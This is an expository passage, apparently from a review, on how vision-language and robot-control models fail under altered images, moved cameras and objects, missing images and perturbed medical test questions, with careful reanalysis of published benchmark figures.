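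More direct support comes from in-context learning, in which the prompt includes a few example images with their answers. This improved results significantly without changing the model's weights, even when the examples came from a somewhat different kind of image. It helped less reliably when the categories appeared at different rates in the examples and the test. A hospital using this method would need examples with a realistic mix of diagnoses, because the model may pick up how common each diagnosis is as well as what it looks like.

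### Familiar answers to altered pictures

A language model can sometimes answer a question about a picture from what it already knows about the subject. Almost every chicken has two legs, so a model that recognises a chicken can answer "How many legs does this animal have?" without counting them. This language prior is useful when a leg is hidden behind a bush, but a model that uses it as a shortcut will give the wrong answer when the picture clearly shows three legs.

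Bayes' rule describes how a prior and visual evidence should combine:

odds of three legs to two = [P(image | three) / P(image | two)] × [P(three) / P(two)]

If two-legged chickens are a million times as common as three-legged ones, the visual evidence must favour three legs by more than a million to one for "three" to be the more probable answer. A clear picture of a three-legged chicken should easily provide that. A model that still answers "two" either extracts much weaker evidence from the picture or gives the prior too much weight.

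In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made 1,392 test images to find out how often this happens. They used image generators to add a leg to 91 kinds of animal and to change well-known logos, and people checked the results. They used code to make altered flags, chessboards and optical illusions, and grids in which one cell broke the pattern. The questions were neutral and didn't mention the usual answer.

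The five models tested were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All of them scored 100% on unaltered versions of the familiar subjects, but they averaged 17.05% on the altered set.

| Subject | Right answer (%) | Usual but wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.12 | 94.14 |
| Logos | 6.13 | 92.98 |
| Flags | 9.25 | 88.92 |
| Chess pieces | 26.25 | 67.92 |
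| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.26 | 93.45 |
| Optical illusions | 50.87 | 49.05 |
| Cells in patterned grids | 22.44 | 43.45 |

The wrong answers on the animals point to the prior rather than to careless counting. An extra leg changes the right answer by only one, so careless counting could also produce the usual number, but it should produce too many legs about as often as too few. Fewer than 4% of the answers were wrong numbers other than the usual one. The illusions row combines classic illusions, on which the models averaged 78%, with altered versions that reverse the right answer, on which they averaged 24%.

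People could count the animals' legs almost perfectly after looking for two seconds, so the models' sharp drop in accuracy on this task is a clear case of brittleness. Under time limits, people's scores across the whole test ranged from about 45% to 96%, so some of the other items may be hard for people too.

Removing the background, or redrawing the pattern to look less familiar, raised the models' accuracy to 38.14% and cut the share of usual answers from 75.70% to 35.12%. Answers that were neither right nor usual rose from about 7% to 27%, so other mistakes replaced about half of the usual answers that disappeared. The models were also bad at counting these objects, a weakness hidden by their prior toward the usual answer.

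Vo and colleagues report that a linear probe could read the number of legs from VLMs' image encoders with 95.26% accuracy. This suggests that the language model did not use a number the encoder had recorded. The probe needs access to an encoder's internal vectors, which the companies behind the five tested models don't publish, so the result can't show where those models went wrong. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026), a study of altered illusions, found that many models keep the same answer when the picture changes. It attributes this to low resolution and mixed-up visual features as well as the language prior.

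Telling the models to check their answers or rely only on the image raised accuracy only marginally, and showing them other altered animals didn't help. Accuracy rose with longer reasoning up to about 40%, then fell, although the questions that led to the longest reasoning may have been harder. With tools, o4-mini's accuracy rose from 23.18% to 25.08%. It used them on fewer than a third of the questions, presumably because the wrong answer already seemed certain.

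Grok 4, a newer model than those five, scored 17.71%, and GPT-5 showed similar failures. Both models date from 2025, so these results are weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra. Size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem, since larger versions of the open models Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL tended to do worse than smaller ones. Models trained specifically to count scored about twice as high as the five general-purpose systems, but still averaged only 36.02%.

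### The same problem in words and in pictures

A model that fails a physics problem with a diagram may have misread the diagram or may not know the physics. In *SeePhys Pro*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these causes with 1,000 problems, each in four versions. The first version is pure text. The second moves the structure, such as the layout of a circuit, into a picture. The third also moves the quantities, such as the voltage at each point, into the picture. The fourth puts everything in one image, with the problem handwritten. The physics and the right answer are the same in all four versions.

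| Who answered | Text only (%) | Structure in picture (%) | Quantities in picture too (%) | Everything in picture (%) | All four versions right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school students | 54.0 | 58.5 | 59.5 | 56.0 | 49.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.0 | 72.0 | 66.5 | 66.5 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.4 | 64.1 | 55.8 | 53.0 | 32.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.0 | 67.0 | 56.5 | 46.5 | 33.5 |
| Average of 15 models | 49.2 | 46.1 | 38.7 | 35.8 | 21.4 |

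(The students, Gemini and Claude worked on 200 of the problems, and GPT-5.4 on the other 800.)

The students did slightly better with pictures than with text alone, but the models lost 13.4 points on average. More than half of that loss came from moving the quantities into the picture. A model then has to read "6 V" and attach it to the right battery. This is the same attribute-binding problem as with the red cube and blue sphere. Handwriting, the last step, lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score by another 10 points but did not lower Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

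When all the information was in the picture, GPT-5.4 solved only 64.8% of the problems it had solved as text, so ignorance of physics can't explain most of the failures. This comparison slightly exaggerates the effect of the picture, because models' answers vary between attempts and GPT-5.4 would also have missed some of those problems on a second attempt at the text. Repeating the text version would show how many. The comparison also doesn't show whether the encoder lost the voltage or the language model attached it to the wrong battery.

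Better scores during training don't guarantee that a model makes better use of images either. When Xiang and colleagues trained models with every image masked, the models' accuracy still rose on ordinary test problems with visible images.

Some models sometimes do better with an image than with equivalent text. *A Failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) found models that could count rectangles and trapeziums in a drawing but did far worse when given the same lines as coordinates.

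Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Perception*, instead replaced each diagram with a description that a person had written. They took the problems that a model had failed with the diagram and counted how many it could now solve:

recovery rate = failures with the image that succeed with the description / all failures with the image

| Model | Physics, image (%) | Physics, description (%) | Physics failures recovered (%) | Geometry, image (%) | Geometry, description (%) | Geometry failures recovered (%) |
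|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.0 | 62.1 | 61 | 65.0 | 67.0 | 54 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18.0 | 22.2 | 19 | 32.8 | 52.2 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.2 | 38.5 | 7 | 39.4 | 46.4 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 27.0 | 28.7 | 9 | 30.2 | 51.0 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 26.2 | 28.7 | 11 | 30.3 | 47.3 | 58 |

A third to more than half of the geometry failures disappeared when the models had a correct description of the figure, so in many cases they could do the mathematics. In physics, only Gemini solved a large share of the problems it had previously failed. The other four models still failed most of theirs, so better vision alone would probably not have helped them much.

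The recovery rate counts only the answers that improved, so it can make the benefit look much larger than it was. Gemini failed 35% of the geometry problems with the image and recovered 54% of those, a gain of about 19 points. If it had kept all its earlier successes, its accuracy would have reached about 84%. It reached 67.0%, so roughly 17 points of right answers must have become wrong, assuming the reported averages come from a single set of problems. Some of those changes may be ordinary variation between attempts, and others may come from details that the descriptions left out. Gemini scored higher, 71.4%, with descriptions it had written itself, so the human ones were not a perfect substitute for the figures.

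The large recovery in geometry is still useful evidence because accuracy also rose for the four open models. Gemini's accuracy barely moved, so its 54% mostly shows how many answers changed.

### When an answer still needs the image

A VLM can use the visual tokens at every step of its answer, but it may not need to. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) found that the model stores information about the whole image in the question's tokens as it processes the question. This helps explain why Abhinandan and colleagues could block attention from the answer to the image without lowering Qwen3-VL's accuracy.

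Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, studied when such blocking does matter. They cut attention to the visual tokens from a chosen point in the answer onward but kept everything the model had already computed. The cost is the knockout loss,

knockout loss = accuracy with access − accuracy after the cut

In the main experiments, Qwen2.5-VL-32B counted coloured shapes in generated scenes and objects in photographs. When the model answered immediately, cutting its access to the image during the answer did not measurably change accuracy, as long as the question's tokens had been able to attend to the image. Cutting access while the model processed the question reduced accuracy.

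In contrast, when the model answered step by step on the coloured shapes, cutting its access to the image near the start of the answer lowered accuracy. The drop was about two thirds as large when access was cut after 32 word pieces, and small after 64. It disappeared when the model was told to reason step by step but had to answer at once, so the instruction itself was not the cause. The model apparently kept using the image as it wrote out its reasoning.

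The content of the text mattered as much as its length. When the researchers supplied a list of every object with its colour, blocking attention to the image no longer reduced accuracy. A list without the colours did not protect accuracy as well. The full list is a valuable control because blocking attention puts a model in a state that did not occur in training, which could damage its answers for unrelated reasons. Such general damage should have lowered accuracy even with the full list.

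The researchers also swapped the stored image information for that of another scene partway through an answer. If they did this before the model had written the colours it needed, its count shifted towards the number in the other scene. A later swap had less effect. Even with the same opening words, the effect of a later cut depended on whether the model had access to the image while processing the question.

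If a knockout lowers accuracy, the answer depended on direct access to the image at that point. If accuracy doesn't fall, the model may still have used the image, because the same information could have reached the answer through the question's tokens. The method also doesn't measure whether the model used the image well. For example, if a model had already miscounted a three-legged chicken's legs as two, blocking its access to the image might not lower its accuracy.

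The timing matters for software that discards visual tokens partway through an answer to save computation. Osaka and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly says a yellow star is in the lower left of a picture. If the user then asks how many green objects are in that corner, the earlier answer does not help because it did not mention their colours. If the software had already discarded the visual tokens, it would have to process the picture again.

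## How changes in the scene affect robot control

A robot's mistakes can change the scene in which it has to act next. If it knocks over a mug, it has to continue with the mug on its side, whereas a VLM that miscounts mugs can start fresh with the next question.

### How errors build up over steps

Suppose a task has n steps, and pₜ is the probability that step t succeeds if all the earlier ones did. Then

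P(task succeeds) = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

With ten independent steps and 95% success on each, the robot completes the task about 60% of the time. If a change in the scene lowers success on each step to 85%, the robot completes the task only about 20% of the time, so a ten-point drop per step lowers overall success by about forty points. The last column below shows what happens if the robot notices every failed step and can retry it once with the same chance of success.

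| Success per step | Ten steps, no retries | Ten steps, one retry each |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 98% |
| 85% | 20% | 80% |

The steps in a real task are rarely independent. If a robot completes every step in 85% of scenes and fails at the first step in the rest, its overall success rate is 85%, no matter how many steps the task has.

A robot's mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely, because they take it away from the scenes in its training demonstrations. Suppose a robot makes a mistake on 5% of steps while it is on the demonstrated path. If it recovers immediately after each mistake, it gets an average of 0.5 steps wrong in a ten-step run. If it never recovers and gets every later step wrong, the average rises to 2.4 steps.

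Some VLAs also carry out several movements without checking the scene. According to *PAIR* (2026), a paper on linking perception to action, OpenVLA-OFT carries out eight movements before it plans again. If a mug slips during the second movement, the robot completes six more before it can respond. *PAIR* uses CALVIN, a test with 1,000 chains of five tasks in an unfamiliar simulated environment, and counts how many tasks in a row the robot completes.

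### Moving the objects

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks for robots. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that its test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except for shifts in the objects' starting positions that are almost too small to see. A VLA can therefore score above 90% by repeating a demonstrated movement. They changed one aspect of the tasks at a time and tested OpenVLA and two newer VLAs, π0 and π0.5. These are the success rates for putting a bowl on a plate:

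| What changed | OpenVLA (%) | π0 (%) | π0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Appearance of the objects | 100 | 99 | 90 |
| Positions of the objects | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wording of the instruction | 100 | 96 | 92 |
| The task itself | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Surroundings | 100 | 96 | 4 |

A person would find the bowl just as easily in its new position, so the third row shows extreme brittleness. π0.5 did better on some other tasks in the same group. With moved objects, it averaged 38% across the group, scoring 98% on putting cream cheese in a bowl but 0% on several other tasks.

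The high scores in the table are weak evidence of robustness, because a robot that replays a learned movement will also succeed when a bowl is recoloured or an instruction is reworded. Neither change affects the movement required. When Zhou and colleagues replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the robot made the same movement and tried to pick up the soup. It made nearly the same movement when they removed the target, and when they replaced the instruction with "xxx".

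The near-zero scores on changed tasks need more caution because they depend on which instruction the evaluation gives the robot, as Singh and Kanjilal (2026) explain in *RageVLA*. π0.5's published average on these tasks is 1%, but an independent evaluation that used the instruction stored with each altered task measured 26%. That is still a poor score, but it suggests that the instruction had more influence than the original result implied.

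### Moving the camera and the arm

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLAs on the same family of tasks with seven kinds of change. The table shows results for five of the models under five kinds of change.

| Model | Original (%) | Camera (%) | Arm's starting pose (%) | Wording (%) | Lighting (%) | Object layout (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 31.6 |
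| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 34.3 |

Changes to the camera and the starting pose reduced performance the most. Both alter the relation between what the robot sees and how it must move, so a learned movement ends in the wrong place. Some of the changes were large, although Fei and colleagues call them modest. They moved the camera to as much as twice its original distance, or around the scene within cones of 15° to 75°, and a view from the far end of that range is very different from the original.

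A second camera on the robot's wrist helped a great deal. It moves with the gripper, so its view stays useful when the main camera moves. Even with the main camera's picture black, three models succeeded between 43% and 67% of the time. With both pictures black, their success rates fell almost to zero, so these robots were not simply replaying a movement.

The layout scores combine two kinds of change. Adding unfamiliar objects to the table reduced several models' success only slightly, but moving the target reduced it sharply. The models had learned to ignore clutter but still relied on the target's usual position.

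OpenVLA-OFT was almost as successful on one group of LIBERO tasks with a blank instruction as with the real one. When it was asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup in a familiar scene, success fell nearly to zero, and the robot tended to keep going for the soup. Ordinary training can encourage a model to rely on the scene instead of the instruction. If each training scene always comes with the same task, the model can determine the right movement from the picture alone.

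Fei and colleagues' claim that the models tend to ignore instructions completely is too strong for the group as a whole. Rewording the instructions lowered π0's score by 33 points, which would not have happened if π0 ignored them. Even OpenVLA-OFT did much worse on LIBERO's longer tasks without instructions.

Combined changes also lowered success more than their separate effects would suggest. If the effects were independent, one change that leaves 80% of a robot's successes and another that leaves 70% would together leave 56%. In tests of OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes, success was consistently lower than this kind of calculation predicts. A real kitchen can easily differ from the training scenes in both camera position and lighting.

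### VLAs that hold up better

More varied training data reduced some of these weaknesses. Fei and colleagues further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs with varied scenes. The model's overall score on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, and its score with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Its score with a changed starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

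*ΔWAM* (2026) describes a world action model, which learns to predict how the scene will change as well as how to move. The paper reports 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, 2.1 points above π0.5, and 96.2% with changed starting poses. Camera changes and large rearrangements of objects remain difficult for the model. *VLA-Δ* (2026), which also trains a model to predict changes in the scene, reports 89.0% with reworded instructions, compared with 82.6% for π0.5. *APT* (2026), which first trains the movement part of the model separately, reached 80.1% with changed layouts but 63.1% with changed starting poses.

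These scores are easier to interpret if the models were not trained on the changes being tested. *Breaking the Vision-Action Shortcut* (2026) therefore trains its models only on the original LIBERO demonstrations and then tests them on all 10,030 LIBERO-Plus cases.

Singh and Kanjilal wanted to make replaying a movement useless. They moved and rotated the objects in LIBERO's demonstrations and recalculated the gripper's path with

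T′_gripper = T′_object · T_object⁻¹ · T_gripper

Each T is a matrix that describes a position and a rotation, and the primes mark the new scene. If a mug moves 10 cm to the right and turns 90°, the recorded approach moves and turns with it. The researchers simulated each new path and kept those that completed the task, which gave them 132,610 training runs. They also gave RageVLA a list of the objects and their positions, which small networks extract from the camera images.

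On LIBERO-PRO, RageVLA averaged 55% on tests with moved objects or changed tasks, while six earlier VLAs averaged between 0% and 11%. RageVLA scored 72% overall, against 53% for π0.5. The overall scores understate the difference, because OpenVLA scored 52% without solving any of the tests with moved objects or changed tasks.

To test whether RageVLA used the list of object positions, Singh and Kanjilal shuffled the positions but left the camera images correct. Success on one group of tasks fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. When they moved the target by 28 cm and gave the correct positions, the robot still succeeded 86.5% of the time. This is good evidence that the robot moves according to where the objects are.

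The results are weaker evidence that RageVLA would cope with an unfamiliar kitchen. The developers tested their own model after a single training run, and its object detector learned from labelled objects in the same simulator. They also didn't vary the objects' colours or textures in training, which may explain why, in the longer tasks, RageVLA did worst when appearances changed. It succeeded mostly on kinds of variation that its training data covered.

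### General-purpose models in control

A general-purpose model can also control a robot without training on demonstrations of the task. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (October 2026), Huang, Wang and colleagues compared four such models on RoboColiseum, a set of simulated robot tasks. Their control software, Agent2Act, gives the model camera images, the robot's measured position and a record of recent actions. The model proposes where the gripper should go, and the software checks that the arm can get there and moves it. Then the model gets new images.

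| System | Instruction following (%) | Spatial reasoning (%) | General manipulation (%) | Robustness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.60 | 82.50 | 46.70 | 79.30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.35 | 78.33 | 45.86 | 80.42 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.50 | 77.71 | 40.01 | 70.40 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85.89 | 69.38 | 38.79 | 73.36 |
| Paimon, a robot policy | 89.61 | 67.91 | 66.13 | 86.53 |

The scores include partial credit for unfinished tasks, so GPT-6 Astra probably finished fewer than 45.86% of the manipulation tasks. Three of the four general-purpose models beat every robot policy on the study's leaderboard at following instructions and spatial reasoning, but all four were well behind every policy at manipulation. The four models did badly at clearing a desk, and Astra and Sol scored zero on continuous sorting.

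The robustness tests repeat the instruction-following tasks with one kind of change at a time. The table shows how much each model's score fell, on a scale of 0 to 1.

| What changed | Astra | Sol | Opus 5.5 | Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background and lighting | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Camera position | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Image quality | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Wording of the instruction | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
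| Robot's starting pose | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The degraded images had missing frames, a partly covered lens or added noise. Sol's score fell from 0.96 to 0.18 on these images. Opus still scored 0.76 on the same cases, so the images must have contained enough information for a much higher score than Sol's. Sol lost less than Opus when the camera moved, so neither model is more robust in general.

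Each model attempted each case only once. Opus led Astra by just 0.0029 in the overall score, which another run could easily reverse. Argon ran at medium reasoning effort because it responded too slowly at high effort, the setting the other models used. Its lower scores may partly reflect this difference. All four models used the same control software, which makes the comparison fairer, but different software might help some more than others. The robot policies kept their own training and control settings, so their lead in manipulation may not be due to the model alone.

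Results in the simulator seem to be a useful guide to results on real robots. *RoboColiseum* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 combinations of robot and task in both settings and found a correlation of 0.9686. Combinations that scored well in one setting therefore tended to score well in the other. The scores themselves could still differ, since the correlation would be perfect even if every real-world score were exactly half the simulated one.

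### Perception, understanding and execution

A robot that drops a pot may have misjudged where the handle was, misunderstood what to do, or moved inaccurately. Yin and colleagues warn that comparing scores across groups of tasks can't separate these causes, and that controlled experiments are needed to do so. Huang and colleagues ran several such experiments with Astra.

Huang and colleagues attribute most of Astra's manipulation failures to a poor understanding of how to handle objects. Misunderstood instructions probably don't explain most of these failures, because Astra did almost perfectly on the instruction-following tasks, which mostly involve picking up a target that is described in different ways. When Astra tried to hold a pot with the original instruction, it lined up the grippers badly. With detailed advice on how to grip the pot, it took both handles and held the pot more steadily.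 The camera and the arm were evidently good enough for a better grip, although this was only one case.

Some failures on a real robot came from perception. Astra repeatedly missed the cloth when it tried to fold a towel using ordinary camera images, but it succeeded once the robot also supplied depth measurements. Even with depth measurements, Astra couldn't complete a longer sequence of folds on a garment, though it could grasp the corners.

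Physical control seems to be the main problem when Astra uses a robot hand with 20 adjustable finger joints. Astra couldn't get a stable grip and failed to stack bowls, even after the researchers supplied the positions of the fingers and palm and the geometric outlines of objects. Astra also failed to line up an Ethernet connector with the port, but the cause is less clear. It may not have seen the last few millimetres of error, or it may have seen them but failed to correct them.

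All four models also scored zero on bowl stacking in the main comparison. They kept failing to grasp the rim until they ran out of steps. Yet they scored between 0.67 and 1.00 on stacking blocks, so they could interpret a stacking task. The scores alone don't show whether the models chose a poor grip or executed a good one inaccurately.

Retries help only if the robot changes something. When Huang and colleagues removed the record of earlier actions, Astra's success at putting a block in a box fell from four out of four to two out of four. In both failures, it picked up the block, then repeated the same unsuccessful attempts to place it. On ten other tasks, removing the comparison between intended and actual movements lowered the number of successes from nine to eight and raised the average number of decisions from 16.7 to 35.6. A difference of one task could be luck, so the extra decisions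 are better evidence that the feedback helped. Even with all the feedback, these ten short tasks took an average of 32.5 minutes each.

Dividing the work between general-purpose models and trained policies could combine the understanding of the former with the physical skill of the latter. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests one such system, in which a planner interprets the instruction and a small network with 56 million parameters controls the arm. The planner handles rewordings of the instruction, so they don't reach the network. But the network had trouble adapting its movements to object positions outside its training data, a problem that a better planner would not fix.

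## How tests can reveal or hide brittleness

The robots in the *LIBERO-Plus* tests failed almost every task when both cameras went black. But on several well-known tests of image understanding, strong vision-language models answer nearly half the questions correctly without receiving any images, so a good score on such a test doesn't show that a model used the images.

### Scores without images

A blind baseline is a model's score on an image test when researchers withhold the images. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, measured it for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six widely used tests, three of them medical. This is the Stanford study that Marcus was responding to. The researchers sent each question in the usual form, left out the image or video, and didn't mention that it was missing. They then calculated

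mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. The averages for individual tests ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical tests towards the top.

Lucky guesses inflate this ratio. Suppose a model scores 70% with images and 50% without them on questions with four options. The raw ratio is 50 / 70, or 71%. But random guessing would score 25%. If the model knows the answers to a share s of the questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is s + (1 − s) / 4. A score of 70% then means that it knows 60% of the answers, and a score of 50% means that it knows 33%. Without images it therefore keeps only 56% of what it knew. The same figure comes directly from

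share kept above chance = (blind − chance) / (full − chance) = (50 − 25) / (70 − 25) = 56%

The correction for chance matters most when a question has few answer options. VQA-RAD, one of the medical tests, has yes-or-no questions about scans. If a model with 80% accuracy on these questions were reduced to guessing at random, it would keep 62.5% of its original accuracy but none of its accuracy above chance.

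Asadi and colleagues published the number of correct blind answers for three of the models, which makes the correction possible. MMMU-Pro has college-level questions with four options, and MedXpertQA-MM has medical questions with five.

| Test and model | With images (%) | Without images (%) | Share kept (%) | Share kept above chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 63 | 45 |
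| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 73 | 57 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 55 | 35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 67 | 52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 75 | 64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 49 | 31 |

All three models do far better than chance without images, which supports a weaker form of the paper's main finding. The paper claims that, for every model and test, accuracy without images was larger than the extra accuracy that images brought. But by its own counts, images added 39.9 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score on MedXpertQA-MM, which was 37.9 without them.

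A model can get these answers from a patient history in the question that points to the diagnosis, from having seen the question in training, or from patterns in how people or programs wrote the questions. To test how much such patterns help, the Stanford researchers took a small language model that can't accept images and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays. On questions it had not seen, it beat all the leading VLMs and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is strong evidence that ReXVQA is a poor test of vision, but much weaker evidence about the VLMs, since a model trained on 100,000 questions from one dataset has an unusual chance to learn that dataset's patterns.

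A high blind score also doesn't prove that a model ignores images when it has them, because it may be able to answer the same question from either the text or the picture. *Mirage Probes* (2026), a study of models' internal activity, points out that nobody can tell from an answer alone whether a model disregarded the image. Comparing answers with and without the image measures the model's use of it only indirectly.

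The wording of the blind test affects accuracy. When the Stanford researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, accuracy fell on all three tests. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, the model did better without the warning in 23 and worse in five. Test designers often tell models to guess when looking for questions that don't need the image, so they probably miss some. Asadi and colleagues suspect that a model uses different cues when it assumes an image is present, but they haven't identified the mechanism.

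Outside a test, the same behaviour is a hazard whenever an image fails to upload. The researchers wrote 200 questions about non-existent images, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", and on average the models confidently described what was in them more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas plate number. Adding a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence made these made-up descriptions more common.

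### Filtering out questions that text can answer

An earlier remedy was to build a test from questions that models can't answer without the image. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) introduced one such test, MMStar. Its researchers gave eight language models 22,401 questions from six existing tests, without the images, and discarded every question that more than two models answered correctly, which left 11,607. Three experts then chose 1,500 that required the image and covered a range of skills. On MMStar, language models without images scored about as well as random guessing or worse, while GPT-4V, the best VLM of the time, scored 57.1% with images.

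The paper also proposed two measures that any test can report:

multimodal gain = score with images − score without images

multimodal leakage = max(0, score without images − score of the original language model)

If a vision-language model scores higher without images than the language model it was built from, it may have memorised some test questions while being trained on images. Sphinx-X-MoE, an open vision-language model, scored 44.8% on MMMU with images and 43.6% without them, a gain of only 1.2 points. The language model it was built from scored 25.7%, so the leakage, measured as the difference between the two scores without images, is 17.9 points.

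But memorisation may not explain all of that, because the original model may have refused some questions or answered in the wrong format. When the researchers put two worked examples in the prompt to reduce such problems, the model scored 35.1%, which would cut the leakage to 8.5 points. The measure gives a reason to look for leaked questions but doesn't estimate how many there were.

*PEAR* (2026), a paper on training VLMs, still uses MMStar as a test whose questions require the image. That description was fair in 2024, but the questions have been public ever since, and a filter based on one generation of models can miss questions that the next generation can answer without the image. MMMU-Pro also filtered out questions that text-only models could solve, yet the three models in the table above scored between 44.6% and 49.6% on it without images.

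Asadi and colleagues therefore propose repeating the filtering for each comparison. Their method, B-Clean, tests every candidate model without the images and removes any question that at least one model answers correctly. With three models, it removed about three quarters of the questions in each of three tests.

Much of that loss would have happened even if the text of the questions revealed nothing about the answers. On a four-option question, three models guessing independently would all be wrong with probability 0.75³, or 42%. Luck alone would therefore remove about 1,000 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions, compared with the 1,302 that B-Clean actually removed. MMStar's rule is less strict because it allows up to two correct answers out of eight, so about 68% of such questions would remain.

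B-Clean can also leave behind questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. On what remained of MicroVQA, a microscopy test with five answer options, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images present, below the 20% expected from guessing. The cleaned scores are therefore a poor measure of how well a model interprets images. Asadi and colleagues recommend them only for ranking the participating models, and even the rankings need careful interpretation. On two tests, the second and third models swapped places after cleaning, but their cleaned scores were within about two points of each other, or roughly five questions on one test and ten on the other.

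### When a changed answer is an error

Blind baselines remove the image completely. A perturbation test changes one aspect of a question, keeps the task solvable and compares the scores. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, used both on medical tests. It started with two sets of multiple-choice questions, named NEJM and JAMA after the medical journals, in which each question pairs a short case description with images.

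Removing the images lowered GPT-5's score from 80.9% to 67.6% on NEJM but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on JAMA. Clinicians who reviewed the tests judged JAMA to be mostly solvable from the text. Its questions can still be good, since doctors also rely on a patient's history, but a high JAMA score is little help to someone who needs software to read scans.

The team then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. Most had little text beyond "What is the diagnosis?" and five options. Without the images, GPT-5 still got 37.7% right, compared with 20% by chance. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, got 3.4% because it usually refused to answer. A score far below chance on this test is therefore a sign of refusals, which are the better response in a clinic when the image is missing.

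In the next tests, the researchers altered the options or the image. Whether a different answer is an error depends on how the alteration affected the right answer.

| Change | Right answer afterwards | GPT-5 before (%) | GPT-5 after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options reordered, image present | Same diagnosis | 66.3 | 70.9 |
| Options reordered, no image | Same, but nothing in the question supports it | 37.7 | 32.0 |
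| Four wrong options replaced by irrelevant ones, image present | Same diagnosis, easier to find | 66.3 | 90.9 |
| Four wrong options replaced by irrelevant ones, no image | Same, but nothing in the question supports it | 37.7 | 20.0 |
| Image replaced by one that fits another option | A different diagnosis | 83.3 | 51.7 |

(The last row uses a separate, smaller set of questions.)

Reordering the options should never change the diagnosis a model chooses. With the image present, GPT-5's accuracy rose slightly after reordering, and none of the other four models tested lost more than 3.4 points. According to the paper's abstract, models "flip answers under trivial prompt changes", but for the order of the options, the evidence comes mainly from runs without images. In those runs the model was guessing, so a different answer is not much of a failure. But the drop in accuracy after reordering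 suggests that some of the correct answers without images came from familiar arrangements of options.

Accuracy can stay about the same even when many individual answers change. GPT-5 went from 116 correct answers out of 175 to 124 after the reordering, but the published averages don't show how many answers changed. Eight could have become right and none wrong, or 30 could have become right and 22 wrong, in which case the order affected at least 52 answers. If b answers improved, c got worse, and the reordering had no real effect on accuracy, the difference b − c would typically be about √(b + c) in size. With b = 30 and c = 22 that is 7.2, so a gain of eight would be unremarkable. With b = 8 and c = 0 it is 2.8, so the same gain would be hard to attribute to chance.

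Replacing a question's wrong options with irrelevant ones makes it easier when the image is present, much as it would for a medical student. Without the image, the same change lowered GPT-5's accuracy to exactly the chance level. A plausible reason is that the original options had served as the clue to the answer. People who write a question about one disease tend to choose wrong answers that resemble it, and a published set of options can also help a model recall the whole question.

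Swapping the image is the most demanding of these tests. The right answer changes, so a model that repeats a previously correct answer is now wrong. GPT-5 lost 31.6 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 33.3. Gu and colleagues interpret these drops as reliance on shortcuts, though they acknowledge that the new images may be harder to read. A model that ignored the new images would have scored close to zero, because most of its earlier answers were right and would now be wrong. GPT-5 scored 51.7%, so it must have responded to many of the new images.

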